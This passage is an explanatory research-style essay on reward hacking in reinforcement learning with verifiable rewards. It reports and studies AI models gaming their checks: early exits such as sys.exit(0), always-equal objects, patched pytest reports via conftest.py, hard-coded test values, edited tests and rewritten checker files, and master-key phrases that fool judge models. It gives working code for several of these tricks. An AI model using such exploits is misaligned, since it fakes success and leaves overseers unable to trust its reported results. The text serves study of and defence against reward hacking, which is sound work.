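# Output-level and strategy-level input independence in reward exploits

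## How a verifier's mistakes become rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic problems and coding exercises. The model writes an answer, a checker accepts or rejects it, and training makes accepted answers more likely. Checkers make mistakes, so some wrong answers pass. A model that learns to earn reward through these mistakes is reward hacking, and the wrong answer or trick that works is an exploit. Some exploits are a single output that passes on every task. Others are procedures that the model has to carry out on each task, producing a different output each time. This difference affects how people can find exploits, and perhaps which ones models learn in training.

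### Three tasks and three bad submissions

A very small coding environment is enough to show all this. Its tasks come from the toy workload that Ray (2026) used to try out code checkers in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*. Each prompt describes the task in words and includes two tests with their expected values, so the model can read the tests while it writes.

| Task | Visible tests |
|---|---|
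| Add two numbers | `add(2, 3) == 5` and `add(10, 4) == 14` |
| Reverse a string | `reverse("abc") == "cba"` and `reverse("hello") == "olleh"` |
| Count vowels | `count_vowels("banana") == 3` and `count_vowels("hello") == 2` |

The submitted program goes to the harness, the code that runs it against the tests and reports the result. This crude harness pastes the two tests below the submission as assertions (statements that stop a Python program with an error if they are false), runs the whole file, and checks the exit status, a number that a process returns when it ends. The reward is 1 if the status is zero, which conventionally means success, and 0 otherwise.

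Here is a submission that earns the 1 on the addition task:

```python
import sys
sys.exit(0)
```

The process exits with status zero at the second line, so the assertions below it never run. Because the text has nothing to do with addition, it also passes unchanged on the other two tasks.

The next one works for string reversal:

```python
def reverse(s):
    return {"abc": "cba", "hello": "olleh"}[s]
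```

This is a lookup table copied from the prompt, and it crashes on any string that the tests leave out. It would fail on the addition task because it doesn't define a function called `add`, but the same trick works there if the model copies different values: `{(2, 3): 5, (10, 4): 14}[(a, b)]`.

The last submission is an ordinary mistake:

```python
def count_vowels(s):
    return sum(c in "aeio" for c in s)
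```

The vowel counter leaves out the letter u. It passes both tests because neither "banana" nor "hello" contains a u, but it would return 2 instead of 4 for "queue". The same omission wouldn't help with adding numbers or reversing strings.

All three have close analogues in published experiments. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open-weight models on competition problems, using an evaluator built on the Python testing tool pytest. A submission could make pytest exit with a successful status before pytest recorded any failed assertion. In the runs where the models had first read synthetic documents about the testing environment, two of them, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, came to favour this exit. For auditing, the team also wrote a stricter evaluator that calls the function directly in a separate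 process and counts a premature ending as a failure. This blocks the early exit but not copied answers, and the passes that the Qwen models still got under the strict evaluator came mainly from hard-coded test cases. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists both the early exit and the special-casing of test inputs among the known hacks for training environments built from software repositories.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) includes two programs written by a trained Qwen3-8B. The first, `sum_squares`, takes a list of numbers and uses a lookup table. It returns 6 for `[1, 2, 3]` and 14 for `[1, 4, 9]`, which are the two visible tests, and 0 for every other list. The second program adds up time intervals but mishandles overlapping ones. It passed because the visible tests happened to contain no overlaps.

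### One round of training

In RLVR, the model being trained is the policy, which can be viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The verifier sets the reward for each response by accepting or rejecting it. In the example, the verifier is the harness plus the rule that status zero counts as a pass. Elsewhere it may be an answer checker or a second language model acting as a judge. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, describes the method as reinforcement learning from human feedback with the learned reward model replaced by a verification function.

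In each round of training, the trainer picks a prompt, such as the vowel task, and the policy samples several responses to it. The verifier marks each response 1 or 0. The training algorithm then changes the policy's parameters so that responses with marks above the group's average become more probable and the others become less probable.

The comparison usually follows Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, proposed. Each response i gets a group-relative advantage:

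`A_i = (r_i − mean) / std`

Here r_i is the response's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the rewards of the whole group. A positive advantage raises the response's probability, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for the vowel task. Seven are honest attempts with bugs that make them fail an assertion, and the eighth is `sys.exit(0)`. The exit gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The exit's advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65, and each honest attempt's is (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38. The exact values depend on how the standard deviation is defined, as *OR Else* (2026) points out for GRPO in general; dividing by seven instead of eight when averaging the squared deviations would give +2.47 and −0.35. Either way, the only program with a positive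 advantage is the one that didn't attempt the task.

Other splits of a group of eight come out like this:

| Accepted responses | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

In the row with two accepted responses, if one is a correct vowel counter and the other is the early exit, both get +1.73. Once the policy usually exits early, a group might contain seven exits and one buggy but honest attempt. The honest attempt then gets −2.65, the strongest push in the table. Eight exits give no push, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent. They prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update on a prompt equals the group's standard deviation times the difference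 between the average gradient of the accepted responses and that of the rejected ones. When every response gets the same mark, the standard deviation is zero, so once every response to a prompt uses the exploit, that prompt no longer trains the policy against it.

All of this requires the exploit to appear among the samples. If the policy writes the exit once in a hundred attempts, about 92% of groups of eight will not contain it, and those groups will not directly reinforce it.

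### Accepted errors

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls a wrong answer that passes the verifier an "accepted error". If R(x, y) = 1 means that the verifier accepts response y to prompt x, and c(x, y) = 1 means that y is correct, then an accepted error is a response with R = 1 and c = 0. Much of the literature calls this a "false positive", and Ray calls it a "silent false positive". The early exit, the lookup table and the vowel counter that omits u are all accepted errors.

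Papers differ on which accepted errors they call reward hacks. Moya and colleagues use the term for all of them. When Khalifa and colleagues score programs on standard coding benchmarks, they use it only for programs that exploit the visible tests, and they class the faulty interval program as an ordinary bug. "Accepted error" is the safer term because the training algorithm treats both kinds the same way.

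This happens because RLVR maximises the probability of acceptance averaged over prompts, which does not include the variable c. Suppose a policy starts with half of its responses accepted and a tenth of those in error, so that 45% of all its responses are both accepted and correct. After some training, the verifier accepts 80% of its responses, but 60% of those are errors, which leaves 32%. The reward curve still rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Moya and colleagues work out when this happens under an idealised, continuous version of training. They find that correctness falls whenever the loss from the shift towards errors outweighs the gain from rising acceptance. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

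More logging of the training run would not help detect a verifier's errors. Moya and colleagues compare two cases with the same verifier and the same starting model, where all accepted responses are correct in the first case but some are errors in the second. Because the verdicts are identical, training generates the same distribution of prompts, responses, verdicts, probabilities and gradients in both cases, so a monitor limited to that record will raise its alarm equally often whether or not errors exist. The premise is narrow, since anyone who reads `sys.exit(0)` can see that it does not count vowels, but they do so using an understanding of the task that the verdicts do not supply. Detecting errors therefore requires information about correctness from outside the reward, such as hidden tests, a human audit or some assumption about what cheating looks like.

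An accepted error is also a lasting source of reward. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and stresses that a wrong program that passes a task's tests once will pass them every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call errors that depend on the response "systematic", as opposed to random flips of the verdict. A count of accepted errors is only as reliable as the stricter check used to find them. In Zhang's audit, a much larger set of tests flagged 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model's runs as false positives, but only 47.57% proved to be wrong code when inspected under written rules.

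### Would a check find it, and would training?

The three submissions show why the exploits that training would find can differ from those that a given detection method would find.

A simple check sends the same text to every task and counts the acceptances. The early exit scores three out of three, while the lookup table for `reverse` and the vowel counter each score one. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) defines the universality of a wrong response as the fraction of prompts that accept it. A response is universal if every prompt accepts it and idiosyncratic if only one does. By this measure, the lookup table is as idiosyncratic as the vowel counter that forgets u, even though copying the expected values would earn reward on all three tasks and forgetting a vowel would earn it on only one.

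So we also need a measure that covers procedures. The early exit is an output-level exploit, which is one fixed response that the verifier wrongly accepts on all or most prompts. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the best-known examples "master keys", strings such as a lone colon that judge models often accept as a correct answer. Copying the visible tests is a strategy-level exploit, which is one procedure that yields a different wrongly accepted response on each prompt. The vowel counter is neither, and "instance-specific error" is an adequate name for it.

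The word "probe" can mean two things in discussions of detection. A fixed-response probe is a test sent to a verifier, like the repeated submission just described. An activation probe is a classifier that reads a model's internal activations to recognise a behaviour. The two examine different objects, so an exploit that escapes one may still be caught by the other. *TestJack* (2026), a work on auditing coding benchmarks, uses the verb "probe" in a sense close to the first, to mean rerunning a suspicious program on a slightly altered input to see whether it breaks.

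The evidence conflicts on how much training adds to the exploits a model starts with. Zhang found that accepted errors reached their long-run share within the first steps and did not grow over 400 steps. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, so the errors seem to have been inherited. Khalifa and colleagues instead found that, after fine-tuning on examples of which about 1.2% contained hacks, two Qwen models went from almost no hacking to peaks of 80 to 90% during reinforcement learning. The models, tasks and exploits all differed, so neither result refutes the other. Li and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is how much of a model's tendency to give a particular wrong answer occurs on prompts that accept it. All prompts train the same parameters, so a reward for `sys.exit(0)` on the addition task can also make it more likely on the vowel task, where it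 earns reward again. The `reverse` lookup table has no identical text on other tasks for a reward to reinforce. Rewarding it could only strengthen a habit of copying, which their experiment does not test for because it tracks identical strings.

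## Exploits that give the same output on every input

The early exit, which passes all three toy tasks unchanged, is an output-level exploit in the strict sense. With R for acceptance and c for correctness, as before, this means a single response y for which

`R(x, y) = 1 and c(x, y) = 0 for every prompt x`

Here, a single fixed response has to work on every prompt. It is a much weaker condition for every prompt to have some accepted wrong answer, which can differ from prompt to prompt. The toy harness would still meet the weaker condition with the early exit blocked, because each task has its own lookup table and its own bugs that happen to pass.

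In practice "every" is too strict. Suppose the toy workload gains a fourth task, which asks for a script that ends immediately with status zero. `sys.exit(0)` is a correct answer to that one, so it is no longer wrong on every prompt, although the harness is as weak as before. The universality measure of Li and colleagues copes with this because it is a fraction. If the verifier wrongly accepts a response h on m(h) of N prompts, then

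`u(h) = m(h) / N`

The early exit's u falls from 1 on the three original tasks to 3/4 on the four. The lookup table for `reverse` and the vowel counter that omits the letter "u" both fall from 1/3 to 1/4. With 1,000 ordinary tasks, the early exit stays at 1 while the other two fall to 1/1,000. The rest of this discussion uses "output-level exploit" more loosely, to mean a response whose universality is well above one half.

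### A training run that ended in one phrase

Zhao and colleagues discovered master keys because one of their training runs went wrong. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge was given the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and returned YES if the response's final answer matched the reference and NO otherwise. Partway through, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the KL divergence rose sharply. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the starting model's, and trainers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward to limit this change.

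After training, the team gave the policy 5,000 other questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Thirteen such phrases made up more than 99% of the responses. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

The run did have a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, and a rough calculation suggests why it made so little difference. Suppose the starting model would have stopped after "Thought Process:" once in 10,000 answers (an invented figure). A policy that stops there 94% of the time then has a KL divergence of at least

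`0.94 × ln(0.94 / 0.0001) + 0.06 × ln(0.06 / 0.9999) ≈ 8.4`

This is a huge shift for a language model, but at 0.01 per unit the penalty reduces the reward by only about 0.08, and the phrase earns about 0.9. These numbers are only a guide because the run also normalised its rewards, which changes the scale. Still, if the judge accepts a fixed phrase on nearly every input, this kind of penalty is small compared with the reward.

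### Ten strings and twelve judges

The team then tested the weakness deliberately with ten strings. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each string as the complete response to every question in five test sets: 1,319 school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), 5,000 harder mathematics problems (MATH), 933 problems from the AIME olympiad qualifier, and two general collections, Multi-subject RLVR (6,000 questions) and NaturalReasoning (5,000). None of the strings answers any question, so a string's universality on a test set is the share of questions for which a judge accepts it.

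| Judge | Mean acceptance (%) | Highest acceptance (%) | String and test set with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | blank space, AIME |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 | blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | "Thought process:", GSM8K |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 54.1 | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
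| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 | "Thought process:", AIME |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 | blank space, NaturalReasoning |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8 | 5.4 | "Respuesta", NaturalReasoning |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | colon, NaturalReasoning |

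For training, the highest rate matters more than the mean, because a policy needs only one string that works. General-Verifier, a model built for checking answers, had an average rate of 9.7%, but it accepted "Thought process:" 87% of the time on AIME.

High accuracy on real responses doesn't mean a judge will reject these exploits. On 500 real responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 and GPT-4o at 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. A judge can be very good at telling right answers from plausible wrong ones and still accept a lone colon, because genuine attempts rarely consist of only a colon.

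The bottom three judges mostly rejected the master keys. Multi-sub RM is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on 160,000 graded answers. To make Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples to the same data, each the opening sentence of a GPT-4o-mini solution, labeled NO. They kept the ten test strings out of the training data. The highest acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%, and Master-RM-7B still agreed with human graders at a kappa of 0.90, so it had not learned to reject everything. The grades on the original 160,000 answers came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts the master keys about two-thirds of the time. Training on those grades did not pass on the fault, presumably because the answers were real attempts, which Qwen2.5-72B mostly graded correctly.

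All twelve judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and the rates could be quite different for current ones.

### The same string under another verifier

On the AIME problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the response "Solution" 90.9% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 37.8%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and o1 0.5%, while neither Master-RM ever accepted it. A response's universality therefore depends on the verifier, so a notation such as u(h, R) would be more accurate than u(h).

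How often a judge accepts the ten strings also depends on the prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted them 0.7% of the time on average on the Multi-subject questions, but 28.2% of the time on AIME. GPT-4o's average rate fell from 10.4% on the Multi-subject questions to 3.6% on AIME. So a ranking of judges by their resistance on one test set may not hold on another.

Acceptance rates depend on the judge's instructions as well as the model, so naming the model is not enough. When the team removed the question from the judge's prompt and left only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. They suspect that large judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of grading the response. They had seen Claude 4 do this occasionally. The drop on GSM8K fits that explanation, but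 the same change only lowered the rate on NaturalReasoning from 62.3% to 50.1%, so there must be another cause there.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the exploit's success rate in some cases and raised it in others. The rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% for Qwen2.5-72B on the Multi-subject questions. It rose from 12.8% to 87.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where that model had been fairly resistant.

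In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried thirteen kinds of attack on judges of mathematical answers, including two that a policy had found during training. One kind, "empty symbols", consists of characters such as a comma or an opening brace. Qwen2.5-72B accepted these on 0.4% of 471 problems, while in the master-key study the same model accepted a comma on 77.3% of the MATH problems. The two teams used different problems and prompts, and Huang and colleagues drew a symbol at random for each problem, whereas the master-key study repeated one string throughout. The comparison doesn't reveal which difference was responsible, but it shows that how often Qwen2.5-72B accepts punctuation depends on the test setup as well as the model.

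### Three fixed attacks on a test harness

An exploit against a harness can work on every task by construction, because every task goes through the same code, whereas the fraction of inputs on which an exploit fools a judge model usually has to be measured. Three harness attacks have become a standard set. They come from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), who found that models which learned to hack their production coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations, as Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Golechha and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both rebuilt the attacks for open-weight models.

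Under pytest, the early exit is usually `os._exit(0)`. The toy example's `sys.exit(0)` raises an exception, which a test framework can catch, whereas `os._exit(0)` ends the process immediately.

The always-equal object lets the tests run but spoils the comparison. Python allows a class to define what `==` means for its objects, so a program can return something that claims to equal whatever the test expects:

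```python
class Same:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def solution(input_str):
    return Same()
```

The exploit makes an assertion such as `solution("3 4") == "7"` true, along with `solution("3 4") == "banana"`. Whether an attack is literally constant can depend on how the tasks name their functions. In the environment that Hu and colleagues built, every task calls a function named `solution` with one string as its input, so the same exploit text works on all of them. It would fail in the toy environment, where the tests call `add`, `reverse` or `count_vowels`, and the policy would have to change the function name for each task.

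The patched test report changes a test's result after the comparison has run normally. When pytest starts, it loads any configuration file called `conftest.py` that it finds next to the tests. This file can contain hooks, functions that pytest calls at fixed points in a run, and a hook can change "failed" to "passed" in the report on each test. The harness let submissions include extra files, so a policy could supply its own `conftest.py`. That file can be identical on every task while the program submitted with it varies, which makes it a constant fragment, like the magic comment that defeats one of the verifiers in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*.

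Hu and colleagues counted a submission as one of these attacks if its code contained one of the mechanisms, it passed the ordinary evaluator, and it failed the strict one. They read 400 of the flagged submissions by hand, half of them exits and half patched reports, and all 400 were genuine hacks. The strict evaluator catches early exits, compares answers as text so that a special `==` has no effect, and never loads the hooks. Universality therefore again depends on the verifier, since the same exit program has a universality of about 1 under the ordinary evaluator and 0 under the strict one.

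How common the attacks became depended on what information the models had about them. In one set of runs, the system prompt described all three attacks. During training, the pass rate under the ordinary evaluator rose while the pass rate under the strict one stayed near zero, and almost all passing submissions were hacks, mainly early exits. This happened with all four models and all five versions of the prompt, including two that called the attacks undesirable. Those two only delayed the hacking and reduced it somewhat.

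In the other set, which used the synthetic documents, the prompt did not mention hacking. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B settled on the patched report, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B took up the exit, but later and less often than the two models that came to favour it. None of them made the always-equal object its main attack. Since all three attacks work on essentially every task in this environment, universality can't explain why one model chose the exit and another the patched report.

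Some of the resulting programs were as minimal as "Thought Process:". The trained Gemma-3-12B usually wrote only `os._exit(0)` in the body of its solution. An ordinary Gemma model that was instructed to use the attack, but not trained to, often described the task or wrote part of a real solution first.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four other models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on competition problems that a strong model solved only about 5% of the time. When the prompt described the attacks, all four learned to hack under most settings. When the information came only from synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Models trained on the documents used the attacks very rarely before reinforcement learning, and the team had to encourage more varied sampling for reinforcement learning to make the attacks more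 frequent.

The institute's team says these attacks are easy to memorise and considers this a limitation of its experiment. Neither replication matches the scale or variety of the training that companies use for their products. That training uses many harnesses, and there may be no single program that passes in all of them.

Some models also copy these attacks from examples. Hu and colleagues showed models passing submissions by a hacking model, each from a different task, and then gave them a new task. After ten examples from the model that patched reports, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a confirmed hack 84.9% of the time. With examples from the model that exited early, the rate was only 18.6%. The team suggests this is because a `conftest.py` file looks like test infrastructure that any project might reuse, whereas a bare exit is obviously unrelated to the problem. Some models rarely copied either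 attack, and GPT-5.5 stayed below 1% throughout the test.

### Always answering "yes"

A policy that answers "yes" to everything has an output as constant as that of the early exit, and it collects half of the available reward on a balanced set of yes/no questions. But if the verifier checks the answer against the right one, the universality of "yes" is zero, because the verifier accepts it only where it is correct and so no prompt has R = 1 and c = 0. On a set where 90% of the answers are "yes", the reward would rise to 0.9 and the universality would still be zero. The fault there is in the choice of questions, so a better verifier would not fix it.

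Now suppose the verifier is a judge model that also accepts "yes" on a fifth of the questions whose answer is "no". The acceptance rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, while the universality is 0.1. Treating the acceptance rate as the error rate would overstate the verifier's error by a factor of six. Master keys avoid this problem because a colon, for example, is never the right answer to an arithmetic question. Li and colleagues also avoided it in their multiplication experiment, where none of the wrong strings that the verifier accepted was the correct answer to any prompt.

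Whether answering "yes" to every question is an exploit also depends on what counts as correct. If the task is to give a valid argument and the verifier checks only the final word, a bare "yes" is wrong on every question. The verifier still accepts it on half of them, so the universality of "yes" is 0.5.

### Accepted on 30% of prompts

GPT-4o accepted a lone colon on 24.4% of the GSM8K questions, and many judge errors fall in this middle range. A string that a verifier wrongly accepts on 30% of prompts is not an output-level exploit as defined here, because it fails on most of them. It isn't an instance-specific error either, since the same string would receive 300 undeserved rewards on 1,000 prompts. It makes sense to report the 30% rate and identify the prompts on which the string is accepted.

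Those prompts might form a recognisable group. If 300 of 1,000 coding tasks go through the crude harness and 700 through a strict evaluator, the early exit has a universality of 0.3 overall, but 1 on the 300 tasks and 0 on the rest. A policy that can tell the two kinds of task apart by their prompts can use the exit as a complete output-level exploit on the 300 and write real programs for the other 700.

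If the accepting prompts are scattered with no visible pattern, the policy has little to go on, and what training does to the string depends on how well the policy is otherwise doing. Suppose the policy produces the string equally often on every prompt, and the verifier accepts a share V of its responses in general. Where the verifier accepts the string, its reward is 1 − V above average. Where the verifier rejects it, the reward is V below average. Over all prompts, this comes to

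`0.3 × (1 − V) − 0.7 × V = 0.3 − V`

Early in training, when V is perhaps 0.1, the average push on the string is +0.2. Once the policy passes half the time, the push is −0.2. This calculation omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation and assumes that a push on one prompt carries over equally to all the others. Li and colleagues derive the same threshold, u − V, from a fuller model, and point out that training could therefore strengthen a partly accepted string at first and suppress it later. Their derivation also needs simplifying assumptions, and they acknowledge that their trained models violate them.

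## Exploits that repeat a procedure but not an output

Universality counts identical responses, so it treats each table of copied test values as a separate error. The copying counts as one exploit only if the definition refers to the procedure that produced the responses.

Let f be a procedure that takes a prompt x and returns a response f(x). A strategy-level exploit is an f for which

`R(x, f(x)) = 1 and c(x, f(x)) = 0 for every prompt x`

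"Every" is too strict here as well. Suppose the toy workload gains a task that asks for logical negation, with one test for True and one for False. A table copied from those two tests is a correct program, because there are no other inputs. So it helps to give procedures a universality too:

`u(f) = (number of prompts x with R(x, f(x)) = 1 and c(x, f(x)) = 0) / N`

Copying the tests scores 3/4 on these four tasks, and "exploit" can again cover anything well above one half.

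### One response, one procedure, or some response

Let W(x, y) mean that the verifier accepts y on prompt x even though y is wrong. Three similar statements about a verifier differ in what must stay fixed. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all".

| Pattern | In symbols | Toy example |
|---|---|---|
| One response for all prompts | ∃y ∀x W(x, y) | The early exit |
| One procedure for all prompts | ∃f ∀x W(x, f(x)) | Copying the visible tests |
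| Some response for each prompt | ∀x ∃y W(x, y) | A different bug in each program |

A single response that works everywhere is also a procedure, one that ignores the prompt. And if one procedure works everywhere, then each prompt has some response that works. The trouble is that the last implication also runs backwards. Take these three programs:

```python
def add(a, b):
    return abs(a) + abs(b)

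def reverse(s):
    return s[::-1].lower()

def count_vowels(s):
    return sum(c in "aeio" for c in s)
```

Each program passes its two tests, but the first fails on negative numbers, the second on capital letters and the third on the letter u. These bugs are unrelated. But a mathematical function is just an assignment of outputs to inputs, so there is an f that assigns the first program to the addition task, the second to the reversal task and the third to the vowel task, and it satisfies the definition. The same construction works for infinitely many prompts, by assigning each one the shortest wrong response that the verifier accepts, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short. If f can be any function, "this verifier has a strategy-level exploit" means only that every task has a gap in its tests. A thinly tested collection like MBPP would already qualify.

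Having one procedure for all tasks doesn't distinguish exploits from honest work either. "Read the description and write a program that satisfies it" is also one procedure with a different output for each task, and only the condition c = 0 excludes it. But that condition still admits some policies that aren't shortcuts. For example, a policy could solve each task properly and then break the program on an untested input, such as by adding `if s == "queue": return 0` to a correct vowel counter. Its programs would be wrong but accepted on nearly every task.

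An obvious repair is to require that f have a short description. "Copy the expected values into a lookup table" stays the same length however many tasks there are, while a list of unrelated bugs needs a new entry for each task. A practical check is to write the procedure down after looking at some tasks and then try it on others, where the list of bugs would fail because it has no entries for them.

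However, a procedure with a short description can require a great deal of computation. "Try all strings in order of length and submit the first one that the verifier accepts" fits on one line, applies to new tasks, and will often end on a wrong answer if the verifier is weak. It is useless in practice, since there are about 10^79 strings of forty printable characters, but requiring a short description doesn't exclude it. That requirement also doesn't exclude solving the task and then breaking the program. Description length also depends on the language used. In Python, copying the tests takes a few lines, while "do what the description says" would take something as large as a language model. For a policy that already understands English, each takes one sentence.

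### Tests that contradict the task

Counting how often models special-case the tests in ordinary coding tasks is laborious, because someone has to decide whether each passing program is a real solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this by making honest success impossible. Claude Sonnet 4 was used to alter the tests of 103 hard competition problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, where a model has to fix a reported issue in a real code repository.

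Each task has two altered versions. In the one-off version, one expected value is wrong. For example, in a problem about counting certain integers, the correct count for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The conflicting version repeats a test with a different expected value, so the same input has to give two different results. In the main experiments, the model could read and edit the tests, but its instructions were not to change them and to stop if they contradicted the description. In the notation above, no response to these tasks has both R = 1 and c = 1, so every pass is an accepted error and the pass rate is the cheating rate.

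In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48% and o3 on 39%. On the conflicting version, the rate fell to 54% for GPT-5 and 50% for Opus 4.1, but rose to 49% for o3. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

Zhong and colleagues found four main kinds of cheating:

| Kind | Example | What changes from task to task |
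|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed an assertion in a scikit-learn test | Which assertion to edit, and how |
| Overloading comparison | GPT-5 made an error code in Django that equals any string | Which value gets the special `==` |
| Recording state | Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted calls and returned a different database name on the second | The inputs, the order of calls and the values |
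| Special-casing | GPT-4.1 hard-coded a string that a Sphinx test expected | The tested inputs and the expected values |

All four are strategy-level in this benchmark because the text a model has to write depends on the repository. This classification depends on the environment as well as the trick. For example, the always-equal object is an output-level exploit in the environment of Hu and colleagues, but in Django, GPT-5 first had to find the value the test compares.

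Exploits that change the check can also repeat either the same output or only the same procedure. Khalifa and colleagues trained two models on a number game in which the model must write an arithmetic expression that uses each given number once and equals a target. The model can also rewrite the file that states the problem and the file that checks the answer. Qwen2.5-7B, which learned from examples that included a few hacks before reinforcement learning, cheated on 96.3% of problems in the final evaluation, nearly always by making the check return True. That same edit works on every problem. Qwen2.5-3B, which went straight to reinforcement learning, cheated on 60.7%, always by changing the target to a number that its expression could reach. This edit varies because the new target has to fit the expression. The models' exploits may have differed because the hacks in the 7B model's examples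 had shown it a particular method.

The cheating rates don't measure how many tasks any one procedure would work on. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 sort the successful cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks into four kinds. GPT-5 and o3 used each kind more than 14% of the time, whereas editing tests made up over 79% of the cheats by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. A model that cheats on 54% of tasks may combine several procedures that each work on fewer tasks, or it may have one that would work on every task but use it only about half the time.

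*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested newer models on the LiveCodeBench half of the benchmark, and the results show that whether one procedure works on every task depends on the tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Every pass was on a one-off task and special-cased the altered test. In those tasks one expected value is wrong, so a branch that returns that value is enough to pass. No model passed a conflicting task, in which two assertions expect different values for the same input and such a branch can't satisfy both.

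A model's cheating rate also varies a lot between sets of impossible tasks. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 20 small tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the task description. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never cheated, although Sonnet 5.5 had cheated on more than a fifth of Ghosh's tasks.

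Some of what these experiments count as cheating may be a reasonable reading of unclear instructions. Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the description, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When they added one sentence saying that the description takes priority, seven models did not cheat in any of 280 episodes. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks fell from 92% with Zhong and colleagues' loosest prompt to 1% with their strictest. If the user might want the tests obeyed, the experimenter is the one deciding that a special case is wrong. Unclear instructions can't explain the high SWE-bench rates, though, because those came from a strict prompt.

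A smaller problem is that altering the SWE-bench tasks broke some of their test files, for example so that they no longer compiled. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones for this reason. Special-casing can't get past a broken test file but editing the tests can, so the published breakdown may overstate the preference for editing. Contradictory tests also occur by accident. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for reward hacking, notes that some of the LiveCodeBench problems it uses have tests that contradict the problem descriptions.

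In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built a training environment from the 103 LiveCodeBench problems with one exploit of each kind, an early exit and hard-coded test values, and described both in the prompt. In the runs where Llama-3.3-70B learned to hack, it did so on nearly 100% of attempts, but that rate counts both exploits together, so it doesn't show which kind the model prefers when both are available.

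### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a strategy-level exploit in logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, labels each train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short general rule that explains the labels. If only the eastbound trains have a red car, a good answer is

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
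```

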